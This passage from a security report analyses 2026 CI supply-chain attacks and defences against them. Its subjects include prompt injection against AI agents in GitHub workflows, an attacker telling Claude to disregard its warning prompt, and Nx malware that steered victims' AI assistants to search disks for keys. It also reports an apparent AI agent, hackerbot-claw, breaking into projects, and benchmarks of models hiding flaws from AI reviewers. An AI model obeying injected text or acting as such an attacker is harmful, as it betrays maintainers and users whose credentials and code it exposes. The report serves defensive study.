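Wang and colleagues collected workflows that call one of about a thousand reusable actions, whereas JAW also finds agents that a workflow starts with an ordinary shell command.

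Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how TaintAWI and JAW treat maintainers. TaintAWI found 881 workflows in which a stranger's text could reach a model and cause harm, then excluded 362, mainly because the action does not run for people without write access. JAW can count such a workflow if a maintainer might start the agent after an attacker has planted hidden text. Fendley and colleagues don't say how many of their 4,174 workflows depend on this.

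TaintAWI's definition is also broader in that it includes workflows where the worst result may be a wrong label. Of its 496 cases, 391 could change something on GitHub, such as a label or a comment, 307 could lead to a shell command or another tool running, and many could do both.

Confirming a finding by reading the workflow can't show whether the model would obey the attacker. Running a copy can, but the researchers supplied the copy's secrets and permissions themselves, and the original may have less worth stealing. JAW's result also depends on the models in use in early 2026. If newer models are harder to fool, JAW's count should fall even if maintainers repair nothing, while TaintAWI's would stay the same.

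Either number could be too low. When Wang and colleagues checked 400 alerts that other scanners had raised but TaintAWI had not, they found 13 real weaknesses. Neither number counts attacks. The Cline release came from a real intruder, while PromptPwnd and Comment and Control were researchers' demonstrations.

TaintAWI's results differ greatly from one action to another:

| Action | Workflows using it | Exploitable | Share | Can restrict who starts it |
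|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Codex | 492 | 14 | 2.8% | Yes |
| Claude Code (base version) | 227 | 20 | 8.8% | No |
| Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 12.7% | No |
| GitHub AI Inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% | No |

Claude Code is by far the most popular of these actions and has the lowest share of exploitable workflows. A likely reason is that it checks who can start it by default, since the base version runs the same agent without this check and has a much higher share. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions that Wang and colleagues examined could restrict who starts them. In its usual form, GitHub AI Inference only returns text, so the danger comes from the scripts that use its answers. Some of those scripts had spread through GitHub's own faulty template.

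### Limiting the harm when the model is fooled

Many maintainers try to protect an agent by adding a warning to its prompt, which can help. In one of its answers at Datadog, Claude said it was ignoring the injected text "per instructions". But the attacker had read those instructions and told Claude to disregard them. Wang and colleagues do not count such a warning as a defence, because it is part of the same text that the attacker is trying to override. A safer design assumes that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions and limits the consequences.

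The simplest limit is to keep the default check on who can start the agent. A project that wants to sort strangers' issues automatically can't do this, so it must rely on the other limits. When a maintainer starts the agent, the workflow should give it the version of the text that the maintainer saw, so that an attacker's later edits don't reach it.

Wang and colleagues suggest putting only the issue's number in the prompt and letting the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. Hamsen and colleagues suggest writing the text to a file for the agent to read. Both methods separate the stranger's words from the maintainer's, which may help a good model. But the model still reads the stranger's words, and Aikido's test attacks on Claude Code succeeded when the model fetched the text itself. Either method is worth using only in addition to stronger measures.

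The agent should have only the credentials its task requires. It normally needs access to the model provider's service, but an agent that chooses labels doesn't need a cloud password or a token that can change code. The job also shouldn't share a cache with a release workflow, as the Cline incident showed.

The agent's tools need equally narrow limits. A list of permitted shell commands provides less protection than it appears to, because a permitted command can often do the same thing as a blocked one. Fendley and colleagues found similar gaps in other partial defences, such as sandboxes that isolated files but left the network open. They recommend restricting every way data can leave, including comments. In the Gemini CLI case, permission to edit an issue was enough for the agent to publish a password.

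Finally, the workflow should treat the model's answer as untrusted text. If the answer should be a label, a script can compare it with a list of permitted labels and reject anything else. The check has to cover every part of the answer. Google's example failed because it validated the labels but not the issue numbers.

Hamsen and colleagues combine most of these rules in a sample workflow that sorts pull requests. One step writes the title to a file. Claude may read only that file and write only to a second one, where it puts a single category. The next step stops the run unless the category is one of three permitted words. Only the last step, which applies the label, receives the workflow token. If an attacker fools Claude completely, the worst result is probably that a pull request gets the wrong label.

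Maintainers should know about two limitations before copying the sample. It gives the whole job permission to request a signed statement of identity, so preventing a fooled model from requesting one depends on the restrictions on Claude's tools. It also uses the ordinary pull_request trigger, under which GitHub withholds secrets from forks. If a stranger opened a pull request from a fork, Claude would have no key for Anthropic's service and the workflow would fail. To sort strangers' submissions, a project would have to run the same steps under a trigger that provides secrets and remove the check on who can start the agent. The project's safety would then depend on the limits on Claude's tools and the check on Claude's answer.

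## Attacks that spread through stolen credentials

The Cline intruder needed a prompt injection to get the first credential, but only a valid npm token to publish the altered release. An attacker who already has a valid token can skip the earlier steps. GitHub and the package indexes treat whoever holds the token as its owner, so safe workflows and an AI reviewer that is hard to fool don't stop the attacker. The largest supply chain attacks of 2026 spread through stolen credentials.

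An attacker with a publishing token can add malicious code to a package that other projects install in their CI. The code finds more tokens there, and the attacker can use some of them to publish more packages. In *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, the security journalist Krebs (2026) describes a crime group, TeamPCP, that repeated this cycle for months.

Suppose an attack starts with one project, and each compromised project leads on average to R more. If R is 2, the tenth round alone adds 1,024 projects. If R is 0.5, the attack dies out after compromising an average of two projects, including the first. R depends on how many projects run the malicious code before someone removes it, and on how many of them keep a useful token where that code can reach it.

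### The second Trivy compromise

The Trivy scanner was a good starting point for such a chain because many organisations run it in CI alongside their secrets. After the February takeover, Aqua Security replaced the credentials it knew the attacker had stolen, but it missed some, and an attacker used them on 19 March 2026 at about 17:43 UTC.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes two ways the attacker reached Trivy's users. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs the scanner in other people's workflows, and all seven tags of a companion action that installs Trivy. The attacker also used a service account to start Trivy's release automation, which published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4.

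Workflows that named one of the moved tags instead of an exact commit ran the malicious code the next time they started. For each tag, the attacker copied the author, dates and message of the original commit, so the history looked normal at a glance. But the copies lacked the GitHub signature that the original commits carried, and a commit dated 2021 followed one from March 2026. A program could easily check for both discrepancies.

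The malicious script stole credentials before running the real scan, so users still got the results they expected. On GitHub's runners, it searched the memory of the program that runs each job, where secrets are held unencrypted. On other machines, it searched more than 50 places for cloud passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

Aqua Security says it contained the attack at 20:38, just under three hours after it began. But its own list of exposure times shows that people could download the malicious program until 21:42, and that trivy-action stayed dangerous until 05:40 the next morning, about 12 hours after the attack began.

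Three days later the attacker published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for ready-to-run software images, and made Aqua's internal repositories public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded the affected images during a period of more than three days. According to CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), the activity on 22 March affected 43 repositories and came partly through a service account that nobody had thought was compromised.

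### What connects it to the February theft

Aqua Security states that the March attacker used access left over from the earlier break-in. CloudSEK supports this, reporting that a token the intruder used after the clean-up of 1 March appeared again in the attack of 19 March.

How the intruder kept access is less certain. According to the public catalogue entry for the incident, reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, Aqua took a few days to replace its credentials and did not cancel them all at once. The entry raises the possibility that an intruder with one working token could have read the replacements as Aqua created them. This would explain why replacing credentials one by one failed.

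The malware contains the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", which anyone could have written. But Aqua Security also found similarities to TeamPCP's earlier tools, and the FBI later attributed the March attack to the group.

It is unclear whether TeamPCP was connected to hackerbot-claw, the apparent AI agent that stole a Trivy token in February. Robert's *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot* reports the Trivy maintainers' view that hackerbot-claw and the author of another suspicious pull request were the same actor, because they shared a country code, a browser signature and a token. CloudSEK cites Aqua's differing assessment that hackerbot-claw looked like a bot scanning GitHub for weak projects, and that its browser signature and behaviour differed from those in the other events. The two accounts disagree about the browser signature. Dream's *TeamPCP* (2026) simply attributes the February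 theft to TeamPCP.

CloudSEK also dates the original theft to 27 February, while hackerbot-claw's successful pull request ran at 03:28 UTC on the 28th. A separate intruder could have carried out the theft earlier, or the dates could differ because of time zones, since it was still the evening of the 27th in Boston, where Aqua posts its updates.

The vulnerable workflow had been open to anyone since October 2025, according to Robert, so two intruders could easily have found it independently. An AI agent may have started the most damaging chain of CI attacks so far, but nobody has shown that it did.

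### From Trivy to Checkmarx and LiteLLM

Within days, TeamPCP used stolen tokens to repeat the tag trick on a second security scanner, Checkmarx's KICS. Dream's *How a Security Scanner Took Down the AI Supply Chain* reports that the attackers moved all 35 release tags of the KICS GitHub action.

The next victim was LiteLLM, a program that connects software to more than 100 language models and has about 95 million downloads a month. Its founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how a flaw in Trivy, a third-party scanner, reached them. All of LiteLLM's CI steps ran in one shared environment on CircleCI, which held permanent passwords for publishing releases. One step ran Trivy without specifying a version. Because the environment was shared, Trivy could read the publishing passwords, although it only needed to read the code.

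On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, someone uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process. A second followed soon after. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) at first said that the incident "may be linked" to Trivy.

The link is now well supported but not fully documented. CloudSEK points out that nobody has published the CI job that ran the malicious scanner, or a record showing which token the attacker gave to PyPI. However, Dream found that the LiteLLM malware sent stolen data to a web address that imitated Checkmarx and was part of the same infrastructure the group had used in the KICS attack.

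The first malicious version of LiteLLM ran only when a program loaded the altered part of the package. The second ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program was using LiteLLM. However, a bug in the second version made each copy of Python start another until the computer froze.

One of the frozen computers belonged to Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch. A code editor plugin had pulled in LiteLLM without McMahon deliberately installing it. *Anatomy of a Supply Chain Attack* recounts how he traced the crash to the package and published the first warning, and how the team used Claude Code to help find the cause. The defenders' use of Claude Code is the only documented use of a language model in the LiteLLM attack.

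PyPI quarantined both versions about 40 minutes after the first appeared. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* attributes the quick discovery to luck, since better-written malware would not have crashed anything. Even in 40 minutes, people and machines would have downloaded LiteLLM about 88,000 times at its average rate, although many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions.

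CloudSEK describes more than 2,500 organisations as potentially exposed in the LiteLLM attack and warns against treating them as confirmed victims, though Krebs, citing CloudSEK, writes that the attack harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. In the press conference transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), Australian police estimated that malicious code from all of the group's attacks had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations and enabled the theft of over half a million credentials. They put the cost of cleaning up in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

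### The worm, TanStack and GitHub's own code

TeamPCP also automated the cycle with a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. The worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, steals CI credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of more packages. Help Net Security's *TeamPCP breached GitHub’s internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension* describes it as the group's own version of a worm that researchers first documented in 2025.

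On 11 May, researchers at Aikido found that attackers had used Mini Shai-Hulud to publish malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM, which checked whether it was affected. The packages included the AI company Mistral's Python library. Help Net Security also names TanStack, a widely used family of JavaScript libraries, among the group's victims. It attributes some of the group's break-ins to the worm but does not specify which.

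A worm of this kind does not need a language model, because no step requires understanding the victim's code. An npm token works the same way for every package it covers, so a fixed program can find those packages, add itself to each and publish the result.

The same month, somebody published the source code of a version of the worm, and TeamPCP offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever used it for the biggest attack. The group scored entrants by how many downloads their compromised packages had. The security company Dataminr, quoted by Krebs, saw the contest as a way to recruit talent and buy access to more victims. The group already had working automation but was apparently still willing to pay for skilled people and fresh credentials.

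GitHub was compromised later in May, after an employee installed a poisoned version of Nx Console, a VS Code editor extension with 2.2 million installations. The attackers used the extension to access and copy GitHub's internal repositories. TeamPCP claimed to have taken about 3,800 of them, a number that GitHub called "directionally consistent" with its own investigation. At that stage, GitHub had found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer information stored outside those repositories.

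Charlie Eriksen, who had exposed prt-scan, told Help Net Security that the community caught the poisoned Nx Console in 11 minutes. He thought the Nx Console compromise was unrelated to the GitHub breach, but a later update to the article identifies it as the cause. The response was extremely fast for this field but came too late for GitHub. Editors often install updates automatically, and a program can copy a computer's saved credentials in seconds.

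GitHub removed the extension, isolated the employee's computer and replaced its most powerful secrets within about a day. Protections against strangers' pull requests could not have helped, because the malicious code never passed through a pull request.

In late August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, who they allege belonged to TeamPCP. The arrests were the first in the investigation and came about five months after the attack on Trivy. By then anyone could obtain the worm's code.

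### LiteLLM's second compromise

After March, LiteLLM separated its CI steps, began replacing permanent publishing passwords with short-lived credentials, and started signing its Docker images. An attacker still compromised the release process on 21 October, and this time LiteLLM's own system built and signed the malicious release.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company's account, traces the attack to a leaked key. On 27 May, someone accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental system for running AI coding agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

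On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token there. The agents needed only enough access to open pull requests, but their token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and could be used to make sensitive changes without a second login step.

The attacker used the stolen credential to add workflows that collected other secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. Publishing a LiteLLM release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started one with the first engineer's token and approved it with the second's.

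One safeguard briefly stopped the attacker, who first tried to redirect the release system through an ordinary proposal but could not get it approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the restriction off, which was more likely to attract attention. Such safeguards offer little protection against someone who steals the owner's token, which Wang concedes could have removed the two-person rule as well.

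LiteLLM noticed the release after about 80 minutes. It did not remove the Docker images until 14:20 UTC, 2 hours and 40 minutes after publication, partly because it was early morning in California and staff had to wake the people with access. LiteLLM then removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation and began cancelling all its tokens.

In all three of the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, defenders dealt with the malicious release much faster than with the credential behind it.

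| Attack | Time until defenders withdrew the release | How long the attacker had already had access |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy, March | 3 to 12 hours | About 20 days |
| LiteLLM, March | 40 minutes | Less than 5 days |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI | 11 days |

Somebody is likely to notice a malicious release, because it is public and thousands of people may run it. Misuse of a stolen token is harder to spot because it looks like the owner's normal activity. In the October attack, the key had been public for four and a half months before the attacker used it, and cancelling it at any time before then would have prevented the attack.

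### GhostAction

The attackers behind GhostAction collect GitHub credentials that have already leaked and use each one to steal from its owner's repositories, so they do not need to compromise a popular package. The campaign first became known in September 2025, when it affected 817 repositories belonging to 327 users and the attackers stole 3,325 secrets. It returned a year later, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026).

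The credentials were most likely personal access tokens from "infostealer" logs, collections of passwords that malware has copied from people's computers. With a token, the attacker reads the project's workflow files to learn the names of its secrets, then adds a workflow disguised as a security audit. The attacker commits it to the main branch under the owner's name, so it runs with full access to those secrets. The workflow also searches every old version of the project's files for passwords that someone committed and later deleted.

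In October 2026 the attacker used the account of Takashi Kitao, who wrote the game engine Pyxel, to add the workflow to 27 repositories. Eight hours later, they used the account of another well-known programmer, Henry Wu, to add it to 318 repositories in 16 minutes. By 9 October the security company Socket had counted more than 500 accounts and tens of thousands of repositories affected in about two days.

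Detection was slow at first. The security company GitGuardian traced the new wave back to 31 August but published its findings about five weeks later, in the week of 5 October. For September alone, it counted 772 public repositories with workflows that targeted 2,577 secrets. Some of those secrets may not have been stolen, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 3,325 from 2025.

GitHub then took steps to stop the malicious workflow from running. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes how the attackers changed their approach. They sent at least one maintainer a fake GitHub security alert that led to a copy of the login page. The page captured the password and two-factor code, then silently authorised an application that could edit the victim's repositories and workflows. The attackers also hid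 malware in a fake font file in 94 repositories. It could infect programmers who opened the project in VS Code, and removing the workflow did not remove it.

So GitHub blocked one method but did not end the campaign. Every leaked token that its owner had not cancelled still worked.

### wfx-loot

The wfx-loot campaign, which began on 10 November 2026, was even larger. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attacker used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. The figures come from Aikido, which discovered the campaign and had published them by 12 November.

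Unlike the pull requests in prt-scan, these were meant only to check that each token worked. They proposed harmless-looking documentation changes from accounts belonging to people with write access. The attacker added the malicious script separately, through a workflow or a package installation step, and within about a minute undid the change and deleted the run and its logs. A missing number in the list of workflow runs was often the only trace.

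About one in six of the pull requests, 10,431 in all, went to repositories that the account did not own but could change as a collaborator or organisation member. A careful maintainer can therefore lose a project's secrets through a colleague's stolen token.

The script ran in more than 1,800 repositories, about 3 per cent of those targeted. Its success rate was lower than prt-scan's 5 to 10 per cent, but the script produced at least 40 times as many break-ins. The true number may be higher because the script also had settings for private repositories, which outside researchers cannot see.

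Stopping the spread was difficult because the script also changed the victims' cloud accounts. It could make an Amazon account trust every other Amazon customer, and it could let the project's workflows sign in to Microsoft's Azure cloud without a password. Both changes let the attacker back in even after the victim had replaced every secret, so someone has to find and undo each change by hand. When Zorz wrote, 92 per cent of the test pull requests were still open, which suggests that most owners had not yet noticed or dealt with them.

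The wfx-loot campaign was significantly more likely to hit accounts that GhostAction had hit in October. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attacker put their script inside GhostAction's malicious workflow, which was still there a month later. Aikido thinks different people ran the two campaigns. Both may have used the same leaked credentials, which work for anyone who has a copy until their owners revoke them.

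### Malware that used the victims' own AI tools

A language model had a clear role in one earlier theft, and the victims supplied the model. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, whose developers also make Nx Console. The attackers had stolen an npm publishing token through a workflow that combined two familiar mistakes, a pull_request_target trigger and a pull request title pasted into a command.

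When a programmer installed one of these versions, the malware checked the computer for AI coding assistants such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it prompted the assistant to search the disk for files likely to contain wallets and keys. The malware then posted what it had collected to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. npm removed the packages within hours, and GitHub hid the repositories, but other people had already had time to copy the contents. Attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make some victims' private repositories public.

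This method helps a thief because the assistant already has permission to read the programmer's files, the victim pays for the model, and a request in plain English looks less like malware to a conventional scanner. However, the assistant can refuse. The Nx compromise was an AI-assisted attack in the terms used here, but a short script could have done the model's job almost as well. The Trivy malware found the same kinds of secrets by searching a fixed list of places.

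### Whether AI or ordinary automation did the most harm

The greatest harm so far has come from ordinary automation using valid credentials. wfx-loot reached more than 1,800 repositories in two days, and TeamPCP's attacks may have affected more than 1,000 organisations, including GitHub. By comparison, the hackerbot-claw agent broke into about five projects and prt-scan into fewer than 45.

GhostAction and wfx-loot look like scripted attacks because they repeated nearly the same steps in thousands of repositories, with the same workflow names and pull request titles. Attackers don't need an AI model to find the names of secrets in a workflow file, since those names follow a standard format that a simple search can pick out. In Zorz's and The Hacker News's descriptions of the campaigns, AI services appear mainly as targets for theft. Both sets of malware looked for OpenAI and Anthropic keys,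 and the October intruder at LiteLLM also searched mainly for keys to AI models. Thieves can use such keys to run models at the victim's expense.

TeamPCP is harder to classify. Its members adapted to each target, changed methods when one stopped working and kept track of access across several companies. Skilled people can do all of this, and police allege that people did, but a model could also have written some of the malware without leaving any sign of it. That would have saved the group time on the work that was already easiest to automate, but its success depended much more on the credentials it held.

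It is not known whether the token hackerbot-claw stole passed to TeamPCP. If it did, an AI agent supplied the first credential for attacks that people and scripts then spread much further. But if Aqua had cancelled every credential the intruder could reach, the token would have been useless by 19 March, and the attackers would have needed another way to break into Checkmarx and LiteLLM later.

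## Automated review of changes and monitoring of runs

Trivy's owners missed some of the credentials an intruder had stolen, and LiteLLM listed a leaked key for cancellation but never cancelled it. Because defenders make such mistakes, they also try to catch attacks in progress, either by inspecting each change as it arrives or by watching what a workflow does as it runs. Language models have made inspecting changes much more practical, since a model can read thousands of them a week and explain each verdict.

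### How BewAIre reviews a change

Datadog receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, most of them from its own developers, and built a system called BewAIre to look for malicious ones. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, describe the first version, and Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, explain a later redesign. BewAIre now works like this:

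1. It receives events from GitHub and selects those that matter for security, such as pull requests and pushes.
2. It extracts the lines that changed and adds context, such as the author and the type of repository. It splits a very large change into pieces and flags the whole change if any piece looks malicious.
3. An inexpensive model labels the change benign or suspicious. A benign label ends the review.
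4. A more capable model investigates the suspicious changes. It can read other files, list earlier commits, look up the author's history and check whether a new dependency imitates a well-known one.
5. If this model decides that the change is malicious, Datadog's security monitoring system raises an alert with the model's reasons. Staff then decide whether to treat it as an incident.

The first model keeps the cost down. Doutre and colleagues estimate that checking a software package of median size costs 2.5 cents on average. If pull requests cost about the same, reviewing all of Datadog's would cost a few hundred dollars a week.

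The drawback is that the second model never receives an attack that the first has cleared. Datadog therefore made the first model quicker to flag changes. The model had also been accepting web addresses that imitated Datadog's own, so an ordinary program now checks addresses against a list of likely imitations.

On 690 test changes, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4 to 99.86 per cent and reduced false alarms from 17 to none. These figures imply 18 mistakes before and one after, so the remaining mistake must be a missed attack. Doutre and colleagues don't say how many of the 690 changes were malicious, so the share of attacks the system caught can't be calculated.

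For the first version, Lamb and colleagues report accuracy above 99.3 per cent but "balanced accuracy" of at least 93.5 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of benign changes passed. If the system passed nearly all the benign changes, it caught about 87 per cent or more of the malicious ones. Datadog, which offers the system to customers, assembled the test examples itself and used past false alarms to adjust the model's instructions, so the system may do less well on unfamiliar code.

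BewAIre can't review a change that never reaches the repository, such as the malicious LiteLLM release that someone uploaded straight to PyPI in March. Datadog therefore also checks npm and PyPI every ten minutes for new versions of important packages. The system detected 95.5 per cent of the malicious packages in Datadog's collection. In May 2026 it flagged a malicious version of the npm package node-ipc within five minutes, and Datadog told its customers less than 50 minutes later.

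### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company receives 10,000 pull requests a week, of which 5 are malicious. Its automated reviewer catches all 5 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, about 100 false alarms. Fewer than 5 per cent of the alerts concern a real attack. If staff spend 15 minutes on each alert, they need about 26 hours a week to find the 5 attacks, and they may start dismissing alerts without reading them properly.

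In general, if a share p of changes is malicious, and the reviewer flags a share d of the malicious changes and a share f of the benign ones, then the share of alerts that are real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). When p is tiny, reducing f helps much more than raising d. With 5 attacks in 10,000 changes, and a reviewer that catches them all, the results are:

| False alarm rate | False alarms a week | Share of alerts that are real |
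|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% | About 100 | 5% |
| 0.03% | About 3 | 63% |

BewAIre's early prototype had a false alarm rate above 10 per cent. Lamb and colleagues report that six months of work on its instructions and test data reduced this to 0.03 per cent. The assumption of five attacks a week is probably too high for most companies. With one attack a month, even the lowest false alarm rate in the table would give about 12 false alarms for each real one, but that is only about three alerts a week, which a security team can easily handle.

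A general-purpose code reviewer would do much worse. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested models on ordinary bugs in short functions. It estimates that if 10 per cent of the code were faulty, 34.7 per cent of rejections would be of correct code. At the same error rates, if only 5 in 10,000 changes were faulty, more than 99 per cent of rejections would be wrong.

The models raised fewer false alarms when asked only for a verdict than when also asked for an explanation and a repair. Security staff need an explanation to judge an alert, so a sensible compromise is to ask for the explanation only after a change looks suspicious. BewAIre does roughly this, though the researchers had not tested it.

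### The attack on datadog-iac-scanner by the clock

BewAIre's alerts about hackerbot-claw allow an unusually precise comparison between the speed of an attack and the speed of the defence. Hamsen and colleagues give these times for 27 February 2026:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:26:25 | The attacker opens the first pull request |
| 05:26:42 | Its command runs and fails |
| 05:26:58 | BewAIre's alert reaches security staff |
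| 05:44:30 | The attacker opens the second pull request |
| 05:44:45 | Its command succeeds |
| 05:46:45 | The attacker pushes a harmless commit to a new branch |
| 16:28 | Datadog merges a fix |

The alert came 33 seconds after the pull request and 16 seconds after the command had run. Datadog was lucky that this first command failed. BewAIre also flagged the second pull request, but it could not stop its command because the workflow did not wait for a verdict. To prevent the second attempt, staff would have had to find the vulnerable workflow and disable it within 18 minutes of the first alert.

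Settings that Datadog had chosen beforehand contained the attack. The workflow's token could write to the repository, and the attacker used it to create a branch. But organisation-wide rules required a pull request for any change to the main branch, restricted who could change release tags, and stopped workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The job also had no important secrets. At Trivy, where the attacker obtained a much more powerful token, fast detection alone would have achieved little.

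The alert was still useful, because it led staff to the flaw and prompted them to check what the attacker had done. Sharma credits Datadog with fixing the workflow within nine hours, but Datadog's timeline puts the fix eleven hours after the first pull request. Hamsen and colleagues do not say whether anyone disabled the workflow in the meantime. If nobody did, the attacker could have kept trying until the fix, and the branch rules would have been the main protection.

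### Elastic's check on workflow changes

Elastic, which makes search and security software, has released a free tool called cicd-abuse-detector for GitHub, GitLab and Microsoft's Azure DevOps. It examines only changes to files that can affect CI or run commands on a programmer's computer, such as workflow files, build scripts, dependency lists and editor settings.

An ordinary program first searches each change for more than 50 warning signs, such as a new pull_request_target trigger or a command that encodes data twice to get it past the log filter. The tool then sends Claude the warning signs it found, the change itself and information about its author. Claude can decide that a warning sign is harmless, or report a danger that matched none of them. Depending on how serious the verdict is, the tool notifies staff or fails a check on the pull request. A failed check can prevent a merge, but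 it doesn't stop other workflows that the same pull request has already started.

The tool can catch mistakes as well as attacks. For example, a workflow might save its whole working folder as a downloadable file. Elastic warns that the standard checkout step leaves the workflow token in that folder by default, so anyone who downloads the file before the job ends may be able to use the token.

Elastic's tool would probably have ignored the pull requests at datadog-iac-scanner, because the malicious command was in the name of a documentation file. It might have flagged the vulnerable workflow when a developer first proposed it, which would have been more useful.

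The tool is better suited to campaigns such as GhostAction, in which the attacker adds a malicious workflow. But an attacker who pushes straight to the main branch can start the workflow before Claude finishes reading it, and anyone who can push can also edit or remove the detector. If a company collects the verdicts from all its repositories in one database, staff may notice one account making the same suspicious change in many places.

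Elastic supplies 19 malicious examples and 4 benign ones for testing. Many of the malicious examples come from the same incidents and attack tools that Elastic used to choose its warning signs, so catching them is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch new attacks. Four benign examples are also far too few to measure the false alarm rate, because a reviewer that wrongly flagged half of all benign changes would still clear all four about 6 per cent of the time.

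### Watching and limiting a run

StepSecurity, Sharma's company, sells a program called Harden-Runner that monitors the network connections leaving a runner. A project lists the servers its jobs normally need, and the program can report or block connections to any others. Blocking the server that hosted hackerbot-claw's script would have kept the script off the runner, whether the attacker had got in through a build file or a branch name.

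Unlike a tool that reviews changes, the program does not have to recognise malicious code, and it can block a connection without waiting for staff to read an alert. However, the project has to keep its list up to date, or the program will block legitimate builds. GitHub has also developed a network firewall for runners.

Network monitoring can miss data that leaves through a permitted service. Lamb and colleagues describe how, in 2025, attackers altered the popular action tj-actions/changed-files to print secrets in the build logs. A strict list of allowed servers might have caught the action downloading its malicious code, but the secrets left through GitHub, which every job has to contact. The prt-scan attacker later used the same route. Monitoring a runner also can't detect someone using a stolen token from another computer.

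Defenders can also compare each build with earlier ones to look for unusual behaviour. Participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) discussed using scripts to find the differences. They thought people would still have to judge which differences mattered, because that requires an experienced developer's knowledge of the project. The comparison also requires a company to keep a large amount of data about past builds.

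Another option is to limit what each part of a job can do. GitHub gives every step in a job the same token permissions, even if only one step needs to write to the repository. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) describes a system that enforces separate permissions for each step while the job runs. In tests that reproduced ten kinds of attack, the system removed write access from about 83 per cent of the steps that had it.

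Granite needs no changes to workflow files, but a project has to run it on its own machines. Unlike GitHub's runners, these may not start clean for each job, which could introduce a new risk. Granite also offers little protection if the step that runs a stranger's code needs write access.

### How often models catch a hidden flaw

The attacks that BewAIre caught contained plainly malicious code, such as a command to download and run an unknown script. A subtler attacker can add a flaw that looks like an honest mistake and exploit it after the project merges the change. Participants at a later meeting, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), found it very hard to judge intent from a single commit. An automated reviewer therefore has to find such flaws whether or not they are deliberate.

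Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDual*, tested automated review by having AI attackers hide flaws in 14 open-source libraries written in C and C++. Six models produced 1,088 working attacks, each with an input that made the software crash. Three of the six then acted as reviewers and had to find and repair the flaws. The researchers checked the repairs by running the inputs again. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped 85 per cent of the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 88 per cent and GPT-6-Sol 91 per cent.

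When the attacker was doing an assigned task, had not seen the project's real solution and added a flaw in a single commit, the reviewers caught nearly all the flaws. When the attacker spread a flaw over several commits in a real history of 50 to 199 commits, 17 to 24 per cent of the attacks survived. On one set of 143 attacks, Sonnet 5 caught 90 per cent when it saw only the relevant commits and 80 per cent when it saw the full history.

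The Claude models usually approved the attacks they missed, while GPT-6-Sol, when it failed, usually rejected the change but repaired the wrong code. This counted as a failure in the test, but a project that closes rejected pull requests would still have been safe. GPT-6-Sol left the code unchanged in only 21 cases, about 2 per cent of the attacks. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often the models reject harmless changes. If GPT-6-Sol often does so, the false alarms could overwhelm a busy project.

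Reviewers caught more attacks when they wrote their own test inputs, whereas a pass from the project's existing tests could falsely reassure them. Using models from different companies also looks worthwhile, since GPT-6-Sol caught 69 per cent of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed. Only 28 attacks got past all three reviewers. However, each extra reviewer adds false alarms, and the researchers did not test these remedies in a working system.

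*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) reported lower detection rates. Six combinations of review tool and model caught between 42 and 79 per cent of 208 attacks when each attack arrived as a single pull request. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because the models in *PRWeaver* were older or smaller, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Most of its attacks also targeted Python web software, where a flaw in login or payment rules may never cause a crash.

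In *PRWeaver*, splitting an attack across several pull requests changed detection by no more than five percentage points. The amount of code the reviewer had to read at once had a much larger effect. Three of the systems caught 16 to 22 per cent of attacks when they read each attack together with 24 genuine pull requests, and 50 to 60 per cent when they read each pull request separately. This supports BewAIre's practice of splitting large changes, although a reviewer also needs enough context to see how the parts relate.

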